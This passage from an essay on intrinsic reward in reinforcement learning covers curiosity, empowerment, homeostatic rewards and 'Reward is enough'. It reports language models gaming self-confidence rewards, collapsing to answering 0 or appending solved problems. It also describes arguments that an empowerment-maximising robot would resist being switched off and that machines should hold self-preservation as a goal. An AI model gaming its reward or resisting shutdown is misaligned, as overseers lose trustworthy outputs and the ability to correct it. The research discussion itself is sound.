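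Without access to the score, agents with the random-network bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. When the score was added, the best agents often found 22 rooms, but they seldom finished the level because they rarely saved keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. The last two doors stand one behind the other, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. The novelty bonus was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening the easier doors.

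Once the same agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the novelty reward led some agents to avoid death and others to risk it, depending on which was less familiar.

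*From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey, describes another remedy, which uses the variance of the prediction errors as the reward instead of their size. All of these measures are meant to separate what an agent has not learned yet from what it cannot learn, and none does so perfectly.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different kind of intrinsic reward in 2005. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses later. The idea comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Think of the world as a telephone line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and its later sensor readings coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the most information that could get through:

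E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is an action or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the later reading gives about the action. The maximum is over every possible way p(a) of picking actions at random. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), point out that the p(a) that achieves this maximum is used only to score the state, not to choose the agent's actions. The agent then heads for states with high scores, where its actions would make a lot of difference to what it senses, whether or not it takes them.

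*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that in a world without chance, the calculation in effect counts the different states that the agent's actions lead to. For example, suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the robot looks two steps ahead, it can reach 13 cells from the open and 6 from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits. In a locked cupboard the size of one cell, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner without being told that corners are bad.

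Empowerment also works well with the television. If the robot has no control over the set, the pictures carry no information about its actions and add nothing to its empowerment. A button that always switches to a different channel at random adds one distinguishable action. This raises the robot's empowerment in the open from 2.32 to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, whether the set has 32 channels or 3,000.

Empowerment is computationally demanding because the agent needs a model of what its actions would do from every state it is considering, and then has to solve an optimisation problem for each state. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that in practice true empowerment can often only be approximated.

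Someone also has to decide how many steps to look ahead and which sensors count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of sensors explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Someone must also decide whether the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance, as in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person working alongside a robot, and instead lets each of the person's actions depend on what has happened so far.

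### Keeping the future varied

An empowered agent has many options but need not use them. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, the agent should actually use them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to spread out over as many future paths of actions and states as possible. They measure the spread by entropy, and find that no other measure has the properties one would intuitively want, such as adding up over time. The agent maximises the expected value of

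Σ γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)]

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α and β set how much variety in actions and in outcomes counts, respectively.

In this theory, agents act to stay alive because terminal states generate no more path entropy (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always has four options and picks among them evenly collects 2 bits a step, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. A room that offers eight options for a single step and then kills the agent is worth only 3 bits, because the entropy is zero at every later step. An agent that has to eat will look for food for the same reason. In simulations, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also obtained behaviour that resembled dancing, hide-and-seek and a basic form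 of altruism.

They present this as a break with reward maximisation because it treats rewards as a means to keep moving, not as the goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also describes the principle as inverting the usual view that curiosity evolved to serve reward. But it writes the quantity as a reward function too, which seems right, because the agent still maximises the expected discounted sum of a single number. Unusually, that number depends on the agent's own policy, since an action adds more variety when the agent was less likely to choose it. If β is above zero, the noisy television becomes attractive again, because a random channel is a varied outcome.

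### Language models that reward their own confidence

Since 2025 researchers have trained language models on signals of this kind. Developers often teach a model to reason by giving it a reward when its final answer matches a known correct one, so somebody has to supply a trusted answer to every problem. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced that reward with the model's own confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The researchers' measure, *self-certainty*, is the distance of those probabilities from an even spread, averaged over the whole response:

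self-certainty = average over positions of KL(U ‖ p)

U gives every token equal probability, p is the model's distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a vocabulary of four tokens and natural logarithms, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The model produced seven responses to each problem, and training made the more confident ones more likely.

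Rewarding a model for being confident about what comes next is nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity. Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test set rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with the correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct answers to the mathematics problems lowered it to 8.5%.

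The obvious puzzle is how a model can improve when nothing tells it which answers are right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that such training mostly makes a model surer of what it already favours. The mechanism is easiest to see with majority voting, the method that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model answers the same question many times, and each response that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. If p is the probability of that answer, a full round of training would change it to

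p′ = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Each round multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by k. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, 73% and 84%. (Real updates go only part of the way each time.) Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula. If the model's favourite answers are mostly right, it improves, and otherwise it gets worse.

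To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with another confidence-based reward. In 22 cases training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong, and in the other three the answer changed between right and wrong. Surprisingly, training on six problems where the best-rewarded responses were mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. So making a model more confident in its own mistakes can improve its answers to other problems, provided its confidence on those problems better matches what is correct.

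Over longer runs the gains disappear. He and colleagues tried five internal signals with many settings, and in nearly every case accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, models still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short responses, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Accuracy held up longest with self-certainty and majority voting.

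*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from late in a majority-vote run. The model worked out 68.4 grams for a question about preparing a sugar solution and the correct formula for one about the top speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Since all its responses to each question agreed on 0, it received the full reward of 1.0 each time. The model earned reward by repeating the same answer, much as a curious agent can earn reward by staying in front of a screen that never stops changing.

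The collapse depends on how many problems the training set contains. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to a bias that all the problems reinforce. Training on N problems gives each one only 1/N of the updates, so the model settles on separate answers more slowly as N grows. But some of the model's parameters push all answers in the same direction, for instance towards a particular number, and every problem strengthens that push. When N is large enough, the shared bias takes over before the separate answers have settled. Ding found that removing the shared direction from a small network stopped the collapse, and restoring the direction brought it back.

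Researchers have proposed ways to prevent collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training stays stable if the cases in which the model's majority answer is wrong are masked, but this requires knowing the right answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers across rephrased versions of a question, and reports that this method was stable in runs where plain majority voting declined sharply. Researchers have not yet settled when training without labels works, according to a literature review in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

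### Who chose the formula?

Sutton and Barto's convention rules out an agent that sets its own reward, and most curiosity rewards respect this. The prediction errors are computed on the same machine as the policy, but the policy can raise them only by finding something surprising. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself, however, can raise its reward just by changing its answers. The model that answered 0 to everything had full control of its reward but no longer solved the problems. Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure when they scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of each response. Computing a reward internally is therefore not an advantage in itself, and an agent can easily satisfy such a reward in useless ways if nothing in the world checks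 it.

Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions about autonomy: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses are its own. Intrinsic rewards do fairly well on the first. On the second, Rafiee and Sutton think these methods move in the right direction but that autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

The designer, not the agent, chose to reward prediction errors, and could as easily have penalized them. With the sign reversed, the same algorithm would learn to sit facing a blank wall, just as the can-collecting robot would learn to avoid cans. The designer also chose the sensors, how far ahead the agent looks, and the weights α and β.

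But the enactivist also has to give up one complaint about reward, that a designer must list in advance what matters to the agent. Nobody did that here. The formula for curiosity has no term for enemies, and the formula for empowerment has none for corners. How good a place is depends on the agent's body and surroundings. If the grid robot could also move diagonally, its empowerment would be 2 bits in the corner and 3.17 on the open floor, with no change to the formula.

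In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge go further and argue that empowerment is intrinsic enough to satisfy the enactivists. An agent with zero empowerment can do nothing to recover, so they take zero as the limit of what it can survive. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment even with a full battery, and they conclude that a robot which maintained its empowerment would try to prevent being switched off. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also preserves its ability to do so, and they compare this loop to autopoiesis.

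The comparison assumes that the agent has something to lose. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that maximising empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious. They say that a robot left switched off will eventually decay, but so will a stored torpedo, and the robot's own activity had not been holding it together. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment stayed alive on scarce energy without anyone having to define death as a bad state. However, the need for energy was a rule of the simulation, and the agents did not use what they ate to build or repair themselves.

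The enactivist's objection has to rest on precariousness, the fact that an organism dies if it stops maintaining itself. A curious agent that finds nothing new gets a low reward and is otherwise unharmed. The objection can't rest only on someone else having chosen the agent's reward formula, because *E. coli* did not choose its receptors either.

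## 2004 to 2024: evolved rewards and rewards from bodily need

Animals do not choose what they find rewarding, just as *E. coli* did not choose its receptors. Textbook reinforcement learning explains little about where rewards come from, because it takes a reward as given and covers how an agent can learn to get more of it. From 2004 onwards, several researchers studied the origin of rewards, some looking to evolution and others to the needs of a body.

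### A critic inside the organism

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, a *critic* in the environment evaluates the agent's behaviour and sends it a reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew the diagram for animals by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment, which includes the animal's motivational system, contains the critic. The "agent" is now only the part that learns and makes decisions, and the organism is the agent plus its internal environment.

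On this view, a pat on the head is a stimulus that the dog's internal environment turns into reward, and the amount may differ from dog to dog.

The mathematics stays the same. The critic is still outside the learner, as Sutton and Barto's convention requires, so the learner still can't set its own reward. But "outside" can now mean outside the learning system or outside the body. Every reward an animal receives comes from outside its learning system but inside its body, so anyone who objects that a reward comes from outside has to specify which they mean.

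Moving the critic inside the agent is also easy. If a chip in the can-collecting robot's chest, rather than a computer in the office, computed its rewards, the robot would behave exactly as before. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) warn in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh wanted to give agents a motivational system that, like an animal's, carries over from one problem to the next, because designers usually write a new reward for each task. They built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. The agent received an intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound that it had failed to predict, a simple form of curiosity. It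 repeated each new effect until the effect became predictable, then moved on. Making the monkey cry out takes 14 basic actions, but an agent that already knows how to work the lights and the music needs far fewer decisions.

### Searching for the best reward

The playroom agent found light and sound interesting because the researchers had decided that it should. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, replaced that decision with a search. They start with a *fitness function* F, which gives a score to an agent's whole life. They then take a candidate reward function r, put a learning agent into a randomly chosen environment, let it learn from r for a lifetime, and score the result with F. After repeating this for many environments and many candidates, they keep the reward function with the highest average fitness:

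r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one agent's life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from r and has no access to F. In nature, evolution performs the search and F is reproductive success.

In one experiment, food and water were in two randomly chosen corners of a 6 × 6 grid. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

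| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 a step for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. When staying hydrated was too rewarding, agents drank plenty but didn't eat enough.

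An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that it has to drink first, but it would have to learn this again in every life. An agent that is also penalized for thirst has that penalty from birth. It still has to learn where the water is, because the water's location changes from one life to the next.

The search can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because that reward is among the candidates. What the experiments add is how large the difference can be. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (which shares its main title with the 2004 paper), simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards had the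 form

r = β₁ × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for repeating an action at once, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so it rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
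| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-only reward typically ate about one worm and got stuck. It had no memory of where it had looked, so its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, which was the one place the next worm would not be. The best reward, which was mostly for novelty and only a little for eating, kept the bird moving.

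Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help by compensating for an agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird behaved randomly whatever its reward. With eight steps or more, it could always plan its way to the worm, and rewarding it for worms was already optimal. Other rewards helped only between these extremes, where a good one sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. When they hid the worm again, a bird with the best reward got about two thirds as many worms per step as an agent that could remember where it had looked.

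Singh and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. They conclude that, because all real agents have limits, designers should often give an agent goals different from their own. This is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the outcome and leave the method to the learner. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is good for anyone writing a reward by hand, since hand-written hints tend to go wrong, as rewarding captures does in chess. Their own rewards came from an extensive search that ran thousands of simulated lives, so some of what the successful agents "knew" was in the reward before those agents had learned anything.

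Singh and colleagues also conclude that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is one of degree. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but they point out that both only predict it.

### Hunger as a reward

A search over lifetimes explains why some rewards survive, but not how a body computes them. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an unmet bodily need creates a *drive*, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. *Homeostasis* is the process that keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Each variable h has a *set point* h*, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points, and the reward is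 the reduction in drive:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The same meal can produce a positive or negative reward, depending on how hungry the animal is. Suppose the only variable is energy, with a set point of 10, and n = m = 1, so that the drive is the distance from 10. If a meal adds 3, an animal at 6 goes to 9, its drive falls from 4 to 1, and the reward is +3. An animal at 9 goes to 12, its drive rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1.

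Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with n > m > 1, which reproduce several familiar facts about animals. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive from a single variable is the square of the distance:

- One unit of food is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal at 6, but only 1 − 0 = 1 to an animal at 9. Food is more rewarding the hungrier the animal is.
- One unit of food is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to an animal at 8 with no other needs. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the same food is worth only about 0.8. Thirst makes food less rewarding.
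- For an animal at 6, two units of food for certain are worth 16 − 4 = 12. A coin toss between four units and nothing is worth 16/2 = 8 on average. The animal avoids the gamble.

So even an agent that maximises expected reward can be very cautious about food.

The central result is that maximising this reward is the same as staying close to the set points. Write D₀ for the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at later steps. The discounted rewards add up to

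D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is already fixed, so the only way to get more reward is to make the later drives smaller. This holds only if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. Suppose one animal's drive goes from 4 to 0 and stays there, while another's goes 4, 4, 8, 0. Without discounting, both collect 4, although the second came much closer to death. With γ = 0.9, the first collects 4 and the second 2.88. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount the future.

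Because the agent learns to predict, it can act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. In a simulation of this experiment, the agent learned to do the same, since warming up early kept its later drives small.

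The theory also offers a way to avoid circular reasoning. If reward is whatever animals seek, then "animals seek reward" can't be wrong, which was the problem with positing hidden rewards for Hanson's lever-pressing animals. But a scientist can measure blood sugar without watching what the animal chooses, so the theory can be tested. For example, it predicts that a portion large enough to overshoot the set point will be less rewarding than a smaller one.

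Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that reward comes from meeting a bodily need. Animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, and food injected into a vein does not reward them although it meets the need. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain estimates a food's effect from its taste, and that the estimate can be wrong. To explain why people overeat rich food, they add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the state of the body. This fits the behaviour, but letting the bonus vary freely from food to food brings back some of the old circularity of inferring reward from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

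Exploration is harder to explain by bodily need. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children start exploring too soon after birth to have had much chance to learn that it leads to food. Bodily need is unlikely to be the only source of reward, and Yoshida and colleagues recommend combining it with curiosity.

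### Simulated animals with an appetite

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal in this way. It had eight joints and two nutrient levels, red and blue, each with a set point of 0. Both levels fell by 0.00015 at each time step, a twentieth of a second, and eating a coloured ball raised the matching level by 0.1. If either level left the range from −1 to 1, the animal "died" and the episode ended. An animal starting at both set points would last about five and a half minutes without eating, and would need about 80 balls of each colour to survive a full 50-minute episode.

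The main part of the reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point. When both nutrients were at −0.5, eating a red ball earned 100 × (0.50 − 0.41) = 9. At the set point, the same ball earned −1. Bad posture and effort also brought small penalties. The reward had no term for walking, turning or looking for balls, but the animal had to learn all of these to feed itself.

The researchers then looked at how the trained animals coped with unbalanced food, which forces an animal to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another. Biologists have described several ways in which real species compromise, and the simulated animals reproduced three of them. As with empowerment, the reward formula stayed the same, and the animal's body, in this case its metabolism, determined which behavior was worthwhile. In one version, for example, a surplus of either nutrient could make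 up for a shortage of the other.

### Machines that could come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as organisms do. They propose robots that are made of soft materials and regulate their own condition, and cite work on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage and on electronics that repair themselves. In their view, feelings express the state of life in a body. They suggest that such machines might come to have something like feelings, and so might care about what they do.

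In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a small version in software. They complain that earlier "homeostatic" systems, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, kept an arbitrary number in range only because they were designed to, and that nothing in how the systems worked depended on that number. Their own network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its *learning rate*, which controls how much it changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. After every 100 images, the network tests a copy of itself on recent examples at the old rate and at the new one. It "ingests" the current digit, and so accepts the change, if the new rate gives better accuracy.

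The researchers then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that what the network had learned became false. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell to near chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. When the labels never changed, the network with the constant learning rate did slightly better.

They describe the network as vulnerable to its own mistakes, since misreading a digit should make it predict the wrong effect. But in their published pseudocode, the new learning rate depends on the predicted label, not the correct one. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7 and ingests it, its learning rate rises as it would for a real 7. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting the learning rate helps in a changing world, but much weaker evidence that vulnerability helps.

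### The parity argument

The optimal-reward framework gives evolution and the designer the same role. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals learn from hunger, pain and play. Sorg and colleagues replace the earlier work's fitness with the designer's goal, and the equations hardly change.

This suggests an argument against the enactivists. Like the can-collecting robot, people did not choose what they find rewarding. If a goal can't be an agent's own when something else fixed the reward behind it, then no person or animal has goals of its own. But they clearly do, as enactivists insist, so a goal can be an agent's own even if the reward behind it was fixed from outside.

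Being designed for somebody else's purpose doesn't seem to prevent an agent from having wants of its own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, and it would be strange to conclude that a sheepdog doesn't really want to herd. The example counts against the objection that a robot serves somebody else's purpose in a way that an animal does not, because a designer has purposes and evolution doesn't.

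The enactivist does better to accept the argument and deny that it matters. *Defining Agency* derives a system's norms from what the system has to do now to keep itself going, and its definition doesn't mention the system's history. A bacterium that chemists assembled for some purpose, molecule for molecule like a natural one, would have no ancestors, but it would need sugar just as much as its natural twin and would die without it. The robot's present condition differs from that of both bacteria, because it doesn't have to collect cans to go on existing.

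The parity argument also gives no reason to think that a robot has its own goals. It only removes one reason for denying it. A thermostat's setting comes from outside too, and that doesn't show that the thermostat has goals of its own.

However, the enactivist's answer doesn't easily account for wants that don't serve survival. A rat doesn't need saccharin to survive, yet it wants saccharin, and that want seems to be the rat's own if any want is. Enactivists can treat some wants of this kind as habits that sustain themselves, like smoking, but animals have taste preferences from early infancy, before any habit could form. A more promising reply is that the rat is making a mistake by the standard of its own body. This reply distinguishes the rat, whose reward can fail to match its needs, from the can-collecting robot, which has no needs.

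### Is a simulated energy store a need?

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* takes the view that an agent's homeostatic variables are not arbitrary.

According to this 2025 paper, the agent has a "vulnerable" body and needs these variables to survive and function. Whether that is true of a simulated animal depends on what happens when a variable runs out.

The limits on the four-legged animal's nutrients provide a standard, separate from its reward, by which a reward can be judged bad. The can-collecting robot has no such standard, so reversing its rewards only gives it a different task. If the designer reverses the simulated animal's rewards, the nutrient limits stay the same, so the animal learns to move away from its set point and its episodes end early. In this respect the animal resembles the mutant bacterium that swims away from sugar.

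But the designer also wrote that standard, and meeting it makes little difference to how the simulated animal works. Its nutrients fall at the same rate whether it walks or stands still, and its joints are as strong at a nutrient level of −0.99 as at 0. At −1, a line in the program ends the episode, and the next one starts with the same neural network, which may have learned from the death. If someone deleted that line, the animal could keep walking with its nutrients at −500. A bacterium could not keep going without nutrients in this way, because its metabolism keeps it in existence.

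Keramati and Gutkin's simulation is an even clearer case. Their agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the set point, and they present this as a model of how animals avoid lethal conditions without experiencing them. But no distance was lethal in the simulation. Even at 400 units, the only effect on the agent would have been a very high drive.

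The digit-classifying network comes closer, because its learning rate affects the process that regulates that rate. However, the rate doesn't fall without regulation. The network with a constant, unregulated rate did slightly better in a stable world.

To meet the enactivist standard, an energy variable would have to sustain the system that regulates it. Suppose a network's connections decayed unless it used energy to renew them, and it could get that energy only by acting well. If it acted badly for long enough, it would lose the connections that produced its behaviour. Jonas would still not count this as life, but it would satisfy the version of enactivism that doesn't require a metabolism. The network would have something to lose even if an engineer could restore it from a backup, just as a patient does even though a doctor can sometimes restart their heart.

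## 2021: the paper "Reward is enough" and its first critics

In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as" serving one end, which is to maximise the reward that an agent gets by acting in its environment. On this view, an animal sees, remembers and communicates because doing so brings it more reward. The hypothesis is about the abilities an animal uses to get food, so it makes no difference whether a simulated animal really needs that food.

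The four researchers, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, also conjecture that an agent that is good at learning by trial and error will become generally intelligent in a rich enough environment. This conjecture is separate from the hypothesis, which could be true however an agent came by its abilities. One could therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that any learning algorithm would produce general intelligence in a reasonable time.

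### One reward, many abilities

AI researchers have usually treated each ability as a separate problem, such as labelling objects in photographs or parsing sentences. Silver and colleagues object that this ignores why an agent has the ability. A program can learn to tell crocodiles from logs, but an animal has to tell them apart because crocodiles might eat it. The approach also produces separate solutions that are hard to combine.

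To avoid hunger, a squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. A kitchen robot might instead be rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who looks in now and then. Silver and colleagues think it would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less of it.

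Their argument has three steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent cannot get as much reward as possible without many different abilities.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities.
3. So one simple reward is enough to produce all of them, without a separate objective for each.

If this is right, the choice of reward should matter little, because the variety comes from the world. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It could first learn to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it might study how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry its own stone, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

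The real example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Earlier Go researchers had used separate methods for openings, local tactics and endgames. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, the program discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead and to balance territory against influence over the rest of the board. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as keeping the king safe.

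### From perception to imitation

Silver and colleagues then apply the argument to abilities that seem hard to get from reward. On perception, they point out that perceiving often requires acting, such as feeling around in a pocket or hitting a nut with a rock to see if it cracks. Looking also takes time, and how much harm a mistake does depends on what the animal is doing. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for someone on the bank. A reward can reflect all of this, whereas the usual test of a vision system only counts its errors on labelled pictures.

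Researchers often model social intelligence as an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment, and argue that this can lead to better play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 a game. If the opponent adapts, a reward-maximising player must adapt too, and may need to bluff or randomise.

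Language was a harder case for the hypothesis even in 2021, because models that only predicted text were already doing well. Silver and colleagues reply that people use language to get things done. A salesperson chooses words that sell, and people facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains. This explains why language is useful, but not how a child learns its grammar. In the conversation AIhub published, Hanson raised an old objection to Skinner, that it is hard to find the reward that eventually teaches a child the past tense. A child says "we go to the store", a parent corrects "go" to "went", and the child says "go" again.

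Silver and colleagues describe generalisation as something that happens within a single life, whereas the term usually means transferring a solution from one dataset or task to another. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and may be injured or face a drought, so it has to keep applying old experience to new situations. They also treat imitation as more than copying a recorded list of a teacher's actions. A baby watching its mother can't observe her muscle commands, has a differently shaped body, and has to work out what is worth copying. An observer can even learn from something that isn't an agent, as when a log fallen across a stream suggests a bridge.

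### The rivals and the disclaimers

Could something other than reward be enough? Silver and colleagues consider several candidates:

- *Prediction* helps an agent understand its experience, but does not tell it which action to choose.
- *Supervised learning* from human examples can reproduce human abilities, but may be limited to what people already do.
- *Offline data*, a fixed record of past behaviour, has the same problem. A huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.
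- *Free-energy minimisation*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains work to reduce surprise, may explain several abilities, but does not let a designer direct an agent towards any goal they like.
- *Evolution* is an example of the hypothesis, they argue, because reproductive success can be seen as one possible reward. Designers can choose other rewards and faster methods.

"Reward is enough" is right that a pure predictor needs some way of choosing actions. But if prediction supplied nearly all of an agent's knowledge and reward only directed it to a task, it would be odd to say that reward had produced the intelligence. The paper's argument against offline data rests on a guess about how far human examples can take a system. Developers have since tested that guess by training models first on human text and then with rewards. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position: General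 Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue for using rewards in the first stage too.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they neither describe how the agent works nor guarantee *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn from a practical amount of experience. How fast abilities emerge, and how far they develop, will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions. They also accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

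Sutton told Hanson that reward is meant to specify the problem, not the solution. He also drew on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery runs it. Sutton placed reinforcement learning mostly in the first of these categories. That describes the hypothesis fairly but fits the conjecture less well, because Silver and colleagues say the conjecture, if correct, offers a complete pathway to building artificial general intelligence.

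### Would the best behaviour need these abilities?

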